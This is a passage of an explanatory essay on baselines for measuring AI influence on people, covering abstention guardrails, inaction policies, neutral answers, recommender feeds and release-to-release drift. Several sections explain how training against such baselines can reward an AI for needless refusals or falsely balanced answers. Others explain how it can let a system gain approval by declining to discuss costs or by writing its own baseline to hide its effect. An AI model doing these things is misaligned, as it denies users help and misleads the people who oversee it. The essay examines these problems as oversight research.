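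Among the 30% of participants who rated their own financial skill highest, 53.3% of those with the selective AI accepted this later advice, compared with 38.2% of those whose AI always advised. Among the rest, acceptance was lower with the selective AI, at 68.1% against 73.4%, though that gap could easily be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that acceptance rose in the first group because confident people find it tiring to keep weighing an AI's recommendations against their own judgement, and the abstentions gave them a rest.

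The changes in the two groups cancel almost exactly when weighted by group size, so an average would show no effect of abstaining. The design cannot separate the abstentions from the explanation that came with them, and it has no group without an AI. Still, the results mean that a refusal on Monday can change how a manager takes advice on Thursday, and a comparison with a refusal on Thursday alone would miss this.

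### Inaction as the formal standard

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against an inaction policy, under which the AI outputs nothing. The person's cognitive state still changes under this policy, because people change their minds without any AI. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting distribution of states over time the natural reward evolution, where "reward" means how the person, in a given state, would rate what the AI does. If Bob had a 10% chance of becoming a conspiracy theorist on his own, that chance is part of the baseline, and an AI influences him whether it lowers the chance to 5% or raises it to 15%.

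One of the eight training objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare also uses the natural evolution, rating the AI's actions by the preferences the person would have had without it. The AI then gains nothing by converting Bob, because the converted Bob's ratings don't count. But the objective can still make an AI push people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but, left to himself, never becomes one. The preferences he would have had without the AI favour poetry, so the AI urges him to become a poet. He does, and he hates his life. The objective also doesn't reward the AI for helping people develop better preferences, because it counts only the ones they would have had anyway.

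Forbidding influence altogether avoids this, but in most of their examples it leaves inaction as the only optimal policy. Carroll and colleagues therefore propose a test that permits some influence. A policy π passes if every version of the person that could come about would rate it at least as highly as the AI's absence:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every possible state θ,

where EU_θ is the total rating that the person in state θ would expect to give. Among the policies that pass, the AI should choose one that cannot be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. Of the eight objectives, only this one guarantees that no version of the person is worse off than without the system.

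Inaction always passes this test, and often nothing else does. Bob as he is now objects to all pushes towards conspiracy theories, so the test rightly rules them out. But every version of the person can veto an action, including versions with poor judgement. Carroll and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and who later wants it to order fast food. If it refuses, the later user may prefer to have no assistant, and her objection alone makes the refusal fail the test. When only inaction passes, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

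Inaction is hard to define for a recommender system because a feed has to put something first. Carroll and colleagues concede that defining inaction is difficult, but they point to earlier attempts to approximate it for such systems and argue that the idea remains useful for theoretical analysis.

Carroll and colleagues describe the baseline as the absence of the system, but their formula uses a system that is present and always does nothing. These are equivalent in their model because only the AI's actions can affect the person. The experiments with sham AIs, invented predictions and deferrals show that this assumption does not hold for real people. A developer who uses the theory therefore has to decide whether the inaction policy stands for an absent system or a present one that does nothing, and the amount of influence detected will depend on that choice.

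### A guardrail that compares answering with abstaining

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, use abstention as the baseline for a safety rule. They propose an AI that only estimates how likely statements are to be true, and they would train it without any reward for what its answers bring about. Separate code decides whether to release each answer. Before it does, it asks the same predictor how likely a harmful event H would be if the system released the answer, and how likely H would be if the system abstained. The designers choose H in advance. The code withholds the answer if

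logit P(H | answer released) − logit P(H | abstention) ≥ α,

where logit means log-odds and α is a limit that the designers set. The comparison changes only this one answer and leaves the system's rule for all other questions as it was. (Bengio and colleagues also define a version for a whole deployment, which compares the system with one that always abstains.)

Because the rule uses log-odds, it allows a smaller absolute increase in risk when harm is rare under abstention than when it is common. With α = 0.5, an answer may raise a 1% risk to about 1.6%, which is less than one additional case of harm per hundred people. It may raise a 30% risk to about 41%, which is about 11 additional cases per hundred.

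Abstaining can trigger a fallback, such as passing the question to a person, and the estimate for abstention then includes the fallback's effects. The rule compares the answer with a refusal as this particular system would deliver it, not with a world without the system.

With no output as the baseline, only harm that answering adds counts against the system. Bengio and colleagues note that they therefore don't need to assume how much harm would occur anyway. That is a sensible simplification for a rule meant to stop an AI from causing catastrophes. It also means that a system that refuses every question has an added risk of zero, whatever happens to the people it turns away.

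Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rule assumes withholding an answer is the cautious option and that nothing happens by default after an abstention. They write that the threshold needs a separate analysis where abstaining is itself risky, and that a system that acts in the world needs a cautious default action to fall back on.

One of their examples comes close to that limit. They imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, with H defined as severe harm to some number of users who were healthy at the start. They use the example to show how many separate misjudgements it would take for a chatbot to make healthy people ill. But under this definition, harm to a user who arrives in crisis and gets a refusal does not count towards H. If the designers widened H to include such users, the refusal would become part of the background against which the rule judges every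 answer.

### What a system learns when refusing is free

A developer could use a refusal as the baseline for an influence penalty in training, as well as for a limit on what the system may release. A refusal then has a penalty of zero by definition, while any useful answer may be penalized. The three drafts for the managers have task rewards of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85 and approval shares of 30%, 50% and 58%, while 40% approve after a refusal. If a refusal earns no task reward, it scores below all three drafts when λ is 1. But the draft that gives both sides moves approval ten points from the baseline, so it scores 0.80 − 0.1λ. When λ is above 8, that score is negative, the other two drafts score lower still, and refusing scores best.

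Uncertainty about the effects also favors a lower α. Bengio and colleagues recommend setting α conservatively to allow for errors in the estimates. If the system overestimates the harm of an answer, it refuses, and the person who needed the answer rarely reports what went wrong without it. If it underestimates the harm, the answer leads to an incident. A developer who adjusts α after each incident will probably keep lowering it.

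A refusal can also influence people. In the managers' case, 30% approve with no system and 40% after a refusal. If the rule takes the refusal as its baseline, it doesn't count this ten-point increase as influence, so a system that gains from approval can raise the approval rate by declining to discuss the costs. Managers who reasoned like the buyers in Grossman's and Milgrom's argument would become suspicious and approve less, but the rule would not protect those who didn't see through the refusal.

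The opposite mistake is to use the world without the AI as the baseline for each reply. Imagine that someone at home has swallowed a dangerous dose of a medicine, and a relative asks an AI what to do. Without any AI, the relative would have phoned the emergency services at once, and the risk of death would have been 4%. Typing the question has already taken time. The last three columns show how much each reply raises or lowers the log-odds of death relative to each baseline. All the figures are invented.

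| Reply | Risk of death | Against a plain refusal | Against a refusal with the emergency number | Against no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 10% | 0 | +0.75 | +0.98 |
| Vague advice | 9% | −0.12 | +0.63 | +0.86 |
| Refusal with the emergency number | 5% | −0.75 | 0 | +0.23 |
| Correct instructions | 2% | −1.69 | −0.95 | −0.71 |

With α = 0.5 and a plain refusal as the baseline, the guardrail lets the vague advice through because it is slightly better than refusing, even though giving the emergency number would have nearly halved the risk. With no AI as the baseline, the guardrail blocks the vague advice, and if its fallback is a plain refusal, this raises the risk from 9% to 10%. The comparison with no AI is right for deciding whether to offer the assistant to the public, but it is useless for choosing a reply, because no reply can recover the minutes the relative has already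 lost.

The refusal with the emergency number works best as a baseline here. The system can produce it, and it is cautious in this situation, unlike a plain refusal. With this baseline, the guardrail replaces the vague advice with a reply that cuts the risk to 5%. Bengio and colleagues ask for this kind of default when abstaining is dangerous. But someone has to recognise the emergency and choose the default beforehand, and the right default for an overdose would not help a manager with a budget question.

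Even this baseline does not require the system to give the correct instructions. A refusal that includes the number stays within the limit, although the instructions would have cut the risk from 5% to 2%. To make the system answer, the developer would have to penalize it for withholding help, for example with a penalty proportional to the difference in risk between its reply and the safest reply available. The system would then have to estimate the risk of every reply, including refusals, and the developer would be comparing it with the best it could have done instead of with doing nothing.

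## A neutral answer as the baseline

A developer can avoid the problems of using a refusal as the baseline by comparing an AI's reply with one that answers the question but takes no side. The managers who rule on computing access would still get help, and only changes in their decisions beyond those produced by the neutral answer would count as the AI's influence. In their example, half of the managers approve after reading a neutral list of reasons for and against. That figure depends on how the list is worded, because an answer can be neutral in several ways.

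### Four neutral answers to one question

Suppose ten engineers have reviewed a request for more computing access, and eight advise against it. The company's old request memos contain 40 arguments about computing access, and 30 favour more of it because the people who wrote them wanted more capacity.

An answer that gives each side equal space offers two reasons for approval and two against, at the same length.

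An answer limited to facts gives the price, the current capacity and how much of it the company uses, with no recommendation, but it can still steer people. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how much of a budget should go to schools. If an AI replies that the current share is 30%, the person may take this as an endorsement of 30%. Similarly, a manager who reads that the company uses 70% of its capacity may conclude that it has enough, but might not if the answer adds that use has doubled in a year.

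An answer can instead give each view space according to its support among informed people. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of political neutrality in two online encyclopedias, requires a neutral article to present significant views in proportion and not to exaggerate fringe ones. By that standard, the engineers' objections should get about four times as much space as the case for approval. Many managers will read such an answer as advice to reject, even though it recommends nothing.

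The last option is to show each manager three arguments drawn at random from the old memos. The memos contain three arguments for approval for every one against, so a manager has a 41% chance of seeing only arguments for approval and a 1% chance of seeing only arguments against.

The table compares the reply under test, after which 58% approve, with each of these answers. The approval shares are invented.

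| Neutral answer | Approval after it | Effect of the tested reply, in points | Effect in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space | 50% | +8 | 0.32 |
| Facts only | 45% | +13 | 0.52 |
| Weight of expert opinion | 25% | +33 | 1.42 |
| Random selection | 65% | −7 | −0.30 |

Under a limit of 0.5 in log-odds, the tested reply passes against the equal-space and random answers and fails against the other two.

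Asking users which answer they consider neutral would not settle which one to use as the baseline. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but by that some people meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. Someone who wanted unpopular views would find an answer that follows expert opinion slanted.

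### Neutral wording and neutral effects

The philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that he thought neutrality of effect was impossible because schools, for example, inevitably tilt the social climate. A developer can follow a fair procedure and aim to favour nobody, but a no-influence baseline needs neutrality of effect.

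Fisher and colleagues conclude that full political neutrality is out of reach for AI, because a moderate view is also a political position and staying out of a dispute favours the stronger side. Nor can anyone be sure of an answer's consequences or its author's intentions. They allow that narrower kinds of neutrality may be possible, such as justifying political principles without ranking ways of life. Even if they are right, an answer could still barely move people on a particular question, and an experiment can test whether it does.

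The experimental evidence is mixed. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the UK to rate feminism from 0 (it has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). Some of them then talked aloud with the AI model GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group only recorded their own views. When the researchers gave the model no stance, it still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough", relative to the control group. It moved them 0.96 points in that direction when told to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, and 0.38 points the other way when told to maintain that it had gone too far.

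If the stance-free model is the baseline, these last two shifts become 0.59 and 0.75 by simple subtraction. The instruction that looked much weaker against the control group now looks stronger. The study covers one model, since retired, and one topic, on which there may be fewer familiar arguments for "too far". The researchers also did not ask the stance-free model for a balanced account.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had American voters discuss policy issues with AI models. Models told to argue one side shifted attitudes by more than 10 percentage points relative to models without such instructions. The uninstructed models had no detectable effect, and the data rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had preregistered as meaningful. However, the researchers measured movement towards each model's own political position,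 so they might have missed a drift in some other direction.

A developer therefore has to test a neutral answer on the question at hand, and that test needs its own baseline. Frantzi and colleagues used people who had no conversation with an AI as their baseline. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI's influence on policy views, had its control group chat with the AI about an unrelated topic, travel. Six of the benchmark's twelve topics concerned chatbots, so just talking to one might have changed people's views.

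### A random feed as natural change

Recommender systems choose which posts or videos people see. A random selection can serve as their baseline, since a feed has no question to which it could give a balanced answer. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used this baseline in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, two years before Micah Carroll and other colleagues proposed the inaction policy. They wanted to know how people's tastes would change "naturally". Ideally, they would have observed people who could see and weigh all the available content for themselves. Since no such people exist, they used a random recommender to approximate having no recommender.

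Carroll and colleagues ran their experiments on simulated users. Each user's tastes and each item were represented as directions, measured in degrees, and engagement was high when the two pointed the same way. Users' tastes started around 130° and gradually shifted towards ones that the content they expected to see would satisfy. Users with tastes around 80°, and especially around 270°, made more predictable choices, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The researchers built in this feature to give the recommender an incentive to change users' tastes.

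A recommender trained for long-term engagement shifted users' tastes away from where they started and concentrated them in one region. One trained only for immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree. When the recommendations were random, tastes stayed more spread out but drifted towards the opposite region.

The penalty works by valuing each chosen item three times, with equal weight:

score = x·u + x·u₀ + x·u_random,

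where x is the item, u the user's current tastes, u₀ the tastes the user started with, and u_random the tastes the user would have developed with random items. An item that only the changed user would enjoy scores well on the first term and badly on the others. The objective thus combines a starting-state baseline with a random one.

| Training | Engagement | Value by starting tastes | Value by random-feed tastes | Combined |
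|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Immediate, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

For long-term training, the penalty raised the combined score from 6.33 to 16.05 and reduced engagement by 30%. The penalty also helped when the recommender trained on a model of users learned from past choices, where the score was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. But the penalized system was trained to maximize this same score, so the result shows that a system can learn to stay near such a baseline and is little evidence of whether users are better off there. Carroll and colleagues say that they can't guarantee the same results with real people, and that their method will also penalize some harmless changes.

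Even the random feed changed the simulated users, who adapted to whatever it contained. An operator who changes the catalogue therefore also changes what counts as natural.

Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, tested a random feed on real people, though without any penalty in training. For most of 2023, an Indian video and image platform replaced the personalized feed of about two million randomly chosen users with a random one. The analysis covers 231,814 active Hindi-language users, including a control group who kept the usual feed. "Random" here meant that the platform gave each treated user randomly drawn preference weights centred on those of the average user.

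Over a month, users given the random feed saw on average 27% fewer toxic posts, meaning abusive posts, particularly attacks on India's Muslim minority. Users who had seen the most toxic content saw about 19 such posts instead of 38, but users who had seen the least saw 13 instead of 10, so the random feed was more harmful for that second group.

Treated users also spent 35% less time on the platform, and the most affected users moved to other apps, so their random baseline was partly another company's algorithm. Kalra's survey found no difference in political attitudes between the groups and was precise enough to rule out a gap of five percentage points. Compared with a random feed, the personalized feed had a large effect on what people saw but no measurable effect on those attitudes.

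### How laboratories test for even-handedness

AI companies that test their chatbots for political neutrality also have to choose a neutral point. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in a pair come from opposing sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. Another AI model judges whether the two replies match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Matching replies count as neutral, so nobody has to write a neutral answer to compare them with.

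Anthropic reported scores of 95% and 94% for two of its own models, 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic chose the topics, mainly from American politics, and weighted them equally. It acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, drawn from the platforms of the major American parties and from cultural disputes. Each topic has five questions, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model penalizes a reply for belittling the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, voicing political opinions as its own, covering only one side, or refusing without good reason. To check the grader, OpenAI wrote reference answers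 that follow its published rules for model behavior. Zero on this scale is an ideal that even these answers do not reach. OpenAI also reports, in *Intellectual freedom by design*, that it consults users and civil society groups across the political spectrum and that their views inform its evaluations.

Others let the public judge what counts as neutral. Andrew Hall and two co-authors asked users how slanted they found popular models, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Most saw a left-leaning slant, and a small change to the prompt made many models seem more neutral and more trustworthy.

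The midpoint can shift depending on which people a model is compared with. Aldahoul and colleagues placed 43 models on the same political scales as members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and voters. Most models looked moderate compared with the justices and, overall, with the legislators, but compared with voters, every model fell on the Democratic side. The format of a test also affects whether a model can appear balanced. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) points out that a questionnaire demanding "agree" or "disagree" makes balance impossible, whereas the model examined in the paper gave several perspectives in reply to all 84 open prompts.

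These choices have political stakes. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicized its test while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against what it called "woke AI". The company tests grade text and do not measure readers' opinions, so a model with a perfect score could still change those opinions, as the stance-free model did in the experiment on feminism.

### What a system learns from a neutral target

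An absolute influence penalty makes its baseline a target, so a baseline answer that gives each side equal space teaches the system false balance when the evidence is one-sided. Suppose all ten engineers confirm that a request would open a security hole. A reply that reports this clearly earns a task reward of 0.90 and lowers approval to 10%. A reply that places the hole beside several minor advantages earns 0.60 and leaves approval at 50%, the equal-space baseline. With a penalty weight of λ, the clear reply scores 0.90 − 0.4λ and the blurred one 0.60, so the blurred reply scores higher whenever λ is above 0.75.

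Existing models show false balance in some settings and not in others. Fisher and colleagues asked several models questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they judged to deserve direct answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of cases and avoided the question in 16.7%. On scientific topics, *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that its three models did not retreat into false balance when users expressed scepticism. One of them, Llama, used about three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus. Neither test involved a model trained towards a neutral baseline, so the results show that models can avoid false balance, but not that they would after such training.

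A baseline that follows expert opinion removes the incentive to describe the security hole vaguely, because approval under that baseline would already be low. But the penalty then discourages replies that correct the experts, even if eight engineers have misread the usage figures.

A neutral target also rewards blandness. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) measures neutrality on questions without a consensus by how often a model answers "debatable", "neutral" or "both". That is reasonable for such questions, but a system could get a perfect score without considering them. Fisher and colleagues give an even emptier example, in which an AI asked how much of the budget should go to schools replies that schools serve pupils aged 5 to 18. Graders can miss this kind of evasion. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 as a grader sometimes rated a pair of replies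 as even-handed although one sounded helpful but did not engage with the request.

Managers often want a recommendation, and a neutral target discourages the AI from giving one. Anthropic trains its models not to take sides on subjects such as abortion, where reasonable people disagree about values. Whether a team with spare budget should approve a cheap upgrade is not that kind of question. If the right advice raises the chance of approval from 50% to 90%, the penalty is 0.4λ, the same as for the security warning, even when the manager asked the AI what to do.

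Whoever writes the neutral answer can change the measured effect. Suppose the writer drops running costs from the list, and 58% of managers then approve, the same share as after the tested reply. The tested reply now has no measured effect. If the system under test writes the list, it can leave out running costs itself. Whoever collects the arguments has the same power if the baseline uses random selection, as does whoever decides which engineers to ask if it uses expert opinion.

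### A baseline that anyone can read

Defenders of neutral baselines can accept most of these objections and still prefer a written text to the alternatives. Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, so one imperfect answer can be closer to neutral than another. They also propose labels, like those on food, that would list a system's political leanings and their sources.

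Publishing a baseline lets people challenge it. If the company publishes its neutral list, the finance director can notice that running costs are missing and ask for them. Nobody can similarly correct an estimate of what a manager would have decided without the AI. A fixed text also lets the company compare every system against the same baseline, and the company can test the text on managers to see how many approve. Anthropic released its prompts and its instructions to the grader, so outsiders can rerun its test and dispute individual items. OpenAI's post includes only a simplified version of its grading instructions.

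This defence is strongest for decisions that recur in similar form, such as requests for computing access. A general assistant answers too many questions for people to write a neutral text for each, so another model would have to write the baselines as questions arrived, and hardly anyone would read them. Inspection also helps auditors more than the people an answer influences. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that models can sway political decisions even when users know the models are biased.

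## A typical system or usual source as the baseline

A developer can also compare an assistant with something that already answers people's questions, such as a rival product or the friend a user would otherwise have asked. These sources influence people too, so the comparison shows only whether the assistant moves people further than the source it replaces, or in a different direction.

### Five versions of "typical"

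The managers who decide requests for computing access could consult at least five ordinary sources. The table compares each source with the reply under test, and 58% of the managers approve after that reply. The other approval shares are invented.

| Source | Approval after it | Effect of the tested reply, in points | Effect in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's previous release | 56% | +2 | 0.08 |
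| Average rival assistant | 60% | −2 | −0.08 |
| A friend who runs a similar team | 52% | +6 | 0.24 |
| Web search | 45% | +13 | 0.52 |
| An independent IT consultant | 35% | +23 | 0.94 |

The previous release is the easiest baseline to use because the developer can ask it the same question as often as necessary. But it probably shares many of the new release's tendencies, and comparing the two can't reveal those.

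The baseline set by an "average rival" depends on how the developer takes the average. Suppose approval is 50% after one rival's replies, 60% after another's and 70% after a third's. The plain average is 60%, but if 80% of users use the first product and 10% use each of the others, the average weighted by users is 53%.

The result of a web search depends on what the manager types and which pages she opens. A friend knows her and may want to please her. A consultant has professional duties but charges for advice, and if the manager would never have paid for a consultant, the AI did not replace one.

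### What people would otherwise have done

Tappin's rule is to compare chatbots with whatever they replace, which excludes comparisons chosen for convenience. One of his examples is a study in which chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but the humans were mostly strangers on the internet. People who have quarrelled with someone are more likely to confide in a spouse or friend, who may take their side at least as readily as a chatbot.

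The rule also excludes using any single row of the table, because managers differ in where they would turn. Suppose that without this AI, 40% would ask a rival assistant, 30% would search the web, 20% would ask a friend, and 10% would decide alone and approve 30% of the time. Overall approval would then be

0.4 × 60% + 0.3 × 45% + 0.2 × 52% + 0.1 × 30% = 50.9%,

and the effect of the tested reply would be about +7 points.

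Now suppose assistants become widely used. Without this one, 80% of managers would ask a rival assistant, 10% would search the web, and 10% would ask a friend, who would ask an assistant and pass on the answer. Wide adoption changes the alternatives, as Tappin warned, so approval under the baseline rises to 58.5% and the effect of the same reply almost disappears, falling to −0.5 points.

Assistants as a whole still have an effect. If, before assistants existed, half of the managers searched the web, 30% asked a friend and 20% decided alone, then about 44% approved, which is 14 points below the share who approve after the tested reply. The −0.5 figure estimates what would change if this one product vanished, while the 14-point figure estimates what changed because assistants spread. A regulator who wants the second but measures the first will wrongly conclude that assistants had no effect.

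Experiments can't easily recover the second figure once AI is widely used. Tappin suggests borrowing methods from research on social media, including studies that pay or ask people to stop using a service. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes one such study from before the 2018 American elections, in which losing access to Facebook reduced people's news consumption and political polarization and raised their reported well-being. But the participants' friends could still use Facebook. Similarly, a manager who gives up her AI assistant for a month can still get advice from friends who kept theirs. Among other methods, usage data miss what people do offline, and surveys depend on memory and stated intentions.

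For deliberate persuasion, Tappin adds that the comparison must include how many people each method reaches. A political campaign without a chatbot might have run a video advertisement, and more people will watch a 30-second video than discuss politics with a chatbot for ten minutes. A chatbot that moves 1% of voters by 10 points shifts the average by 0.1 points, while an advertisement that moves half of voters by one point shifts it by 0.5.

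### Distance from a reference policy

Kanwal and Tran turn a comparison of this kind into a limit on what an AI may do. They call the limit bounded influence. It compares a person's preferences θ under the AI's policy π with the preferences the person would have under a reference policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]),

where E is the expected value at time t and d is a measure of distance. A policy is admissible only if the sum of all the gaps Δ(t) stays within a budget B and no single gap exceeds a maximum δ. Kanwal and Tran regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, so they don't require the gap to be zero. They also let the reference vary with the setting. Minimal intervention may suit some uses, but in education they suggest a human tutor.

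Suppose a pupil's liking for mathematics starts at 40 on a scale of 0 to 100. It would rise by one point a week with a human tutor, and it rises by two with an AI tutor. After ten weeks the pupil is at 60 instead of 50, and the weekly gaps add up to 0 + 1 + … + 10 = 55. With no tutor the pupil would stay at 40, and the gaps from that baseline add up to 110. Using the human tutor as the baseline therefore halves the AI's measured influence, which is reasonable because teaching is supposed to change pupils.

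A dull AI tutor that leaves the pupil at 40 also has a total of 55 against the human tutor, so the constraint can't distinguish it from the tutor that inspires. The constraint also compares averages, which can hide opposite changes in different pupils. Kanwal and Tran intend the maximum δ to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits how far apart the two paths may be at any moment, so a pupil could still change quickly within that limit.

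Bounded influence is one of five constraints Kanwal and Tran propose, and others cover some of these cases. One requires that the person, looking back at the end, still endorses how things went. Another requires that factual errors behind the person's preferences do not grow. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of π₀ open, and they concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where existing preferences encode harm, as with addiction or discrimination. A human reference can have the same weakness. If tutors in some region usually steer girls away from mathematics, an AI that encourages them uses up its influence budget.

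Turner's "dumber" policy, from the discussion of Vika's post, is another possible reference. He meant it for a single-step baseline, which compares the agent's action at every step with what the simple policy would do there, so the agent in effect learns to improve on that policy. For the managers, it could be a small model trained only to summarize a request and its costs. Unlike a human tutor, this model is available for every reply. But nobody would otherwise have consulted it, so the comparison measures what the stronger system adds to the small model, not the effect of replacing whatever people would have used.

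### Ten releases that all pass

Comparing each release only with the one before it leaves earlier effects in place, as a single-step baseline does. Suppose a release passes if it moves approval by no more than 2 percentage points. Approval starts at 50%, and each release raises it by 2 points. After ten releases, all of which pass, approval is 70%. No release moves approval by more than 0.1 in log-odds, but the total change is 0.85. The seventh release would have exceeded the log-odds limit of 0.5 if it had been compared with the original system.

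Drift this large requires steady pressure in one direction. If each release were equally likely to raise or lower approval by 2 points, approval after ten releases would typically be about 6 points from where it started. So the rule works tolerably against random variation and worst against a system that gains from approval and pushes for it a little harder with each release.

Medical researchers call this problem biocreep. In a non-inferiority trial, a new treatment passes if it is not worse than the existing one by more than an accepted margin. Lev, Borovoi and colleagues (2026), in *A victim of its own progress*, warn that small losses can go unnoticed when researchers test drug B only against A and then C only against B. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found the same risk with stents and artificial valves. The margins in trials of such devices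 often allowed a relative increase of more than 50% in bad outcomes. If three successive generations of a device each raised the rate of bad outcomes by 50%, the last would have about 3.4 times the original rate.

A chain of comparisons can also lead back to a different kind of product. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* traced the origins of devices that American regulators cleared because they resembled earlier ones. More than a third of the AI devices descended from devices without AI, and in radiology the AI's task often changed along the chain.

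Small steps are also hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 52% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 9,800 managers in each group. Detecting a rise from 50% to 70% takes about 90 per group. A company that tests each release on a few hundred people will pass most 2-point shifts because it can't detect them. Leakage between the groups makes this worse. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly passing an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Managers assigned the new release who keep the old one open in another window would have the same effect.

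Automatic checks catch only some of the change. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring how often two consecutive versions choose different types of outcome (such as answering, abstaining or passing it to a person) for the same request. It recommends testing each update on a permanent set of requests as well as a fresh one. But it acknowledges that this measure of disagreement misses changes in an answer's content. If all ten releases answer every request, the measure stays at zero while approval rises by 20 points.

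Actual releases can differ by much more than 2 points, at least on benchmarks. *The Moving Target* (2026) audited four lines of open chat models. The standard deviation of the change from one release to the next was 12.9 points on fairness-related tests, 11.7 on a truthfulness test and 7.5 on safety-related tests. Fairness and safety scores tended to rise, while truthfulness scores tended to fall. The sample is small and the tests don't measure influence on users, but the audit supports the paper's advice to measure again after each release instead of reusing an old score.

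### Freezing the reference

The obvious remedy is to compare every release with one fixed system. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents* recommends a constant, high-quality comparator for antibiotic trials for this reason, and Lev and colleagues want margins in migraine trials to be based on the original placebo results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead fixes a date for one of its biological and chemical risk thresholds, which depends on how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. The company's later *Frontier Governance Framework* also uses 2021.

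A fixed baseline becomes outdated as conditions change. Suppose the price of computing capacity halves, and an accurate reply now leads 70% of managers to approve. If the developer still uses the old approval rate of 50% as the baseline, the reply appears to have an effect of 20 points. Rerunning the old release on today's requests doesn't help if it still uses the old price. If the developer gives it the new price list, perhaps 68% approve and the measured effect is 2 points. But somebody then has to decide which changes in the world to include in the old release's information. New prices clearly belong there, but it is harder to decide whether to include a new argument for expansion that the managers first heard from last year's release.

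People also change, so it gets harder each year to recruit a control group that uses only the tools of 2021 and has no habits formed by later ones. Lev and colleagues describe a similar change in migraine research, where effective drugs have made untreated patients an artificial creation of the trial.

A developer can combine the two comparisons by limiting each release to a change of 2 points from the previous release and 6 points from a fixed reference, and renewing the reference after every ten releases. This cuts the most that ten releases can add from 20 points to 6, though drift can continue because each renewal permits another 6 points. Publishing the reasons for each renewal would let outsiders check whether the world had changed or only the product.

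### When either assistant would have been enough

A fixed reference still misses the influence of two systems that push decisions the same way at the same time. Suppose the managers can use assistants A and B, which both recommend approval. With neither, 30% approve. With A, B or both, 60% approve. Removing either assistant changes nothing because the other remains, so this test gives each an effect of zero, although together they raised approval by 30 points. Comparing A with a typical rival is the same test, because it replaces A with something like B.

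Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when either of two causes would have produced it alone. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) describes two agents that accelerate from opposite sides towards a third one standing between them. The paper's measure assigns neither of them any responsibility for leaving the third with no way to avoid a collision, because the other would have hit it anyway. The paper recommends measures of group responsibility for such cases.

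The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a group's effect among its members. Imagine that the assistants arrive one at a time, and credit each with the change it makes on arrival. If A comes first, it adds 30 points and B adds none. If B comes first, the credits are reversed. Averaging over both orders gives each assistant 15 points, and the shares add up to the full 30. For any number n of participants, the share of participant i is

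φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, |S| is the size of that group, and v(S) is the result when only S is present.

The method also covers mixed cases. Suppose an approval needs the finance director's signature and a favourable reply from at least one of two assistants. Removing the director blocks the approval but removing either assistant alone doesn't, so the simple test attributes everything to the director. Of the six orders in which the three can arrive, the director's arrival completes the approval in four and each assistant's does in one, so the shares are two-thirds, one-sixth and one-sixth. The method can also handle chance. In a traffic example in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), two agents both choose not to brake, and their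 shares of responsibility for the crash are 0.64 and 0.24.

This method is more complicated because it needs a measurement for every combination of sources. Two assistants require four measurements, the five sources in the first table require 32, and ten sources require 1,024. Nobody can arrange some of these combinations, such as managers without friends. The calculation also still needs a baseline, because v must have a value when nobody is present, and the 30% used here is one of the no-output figures.

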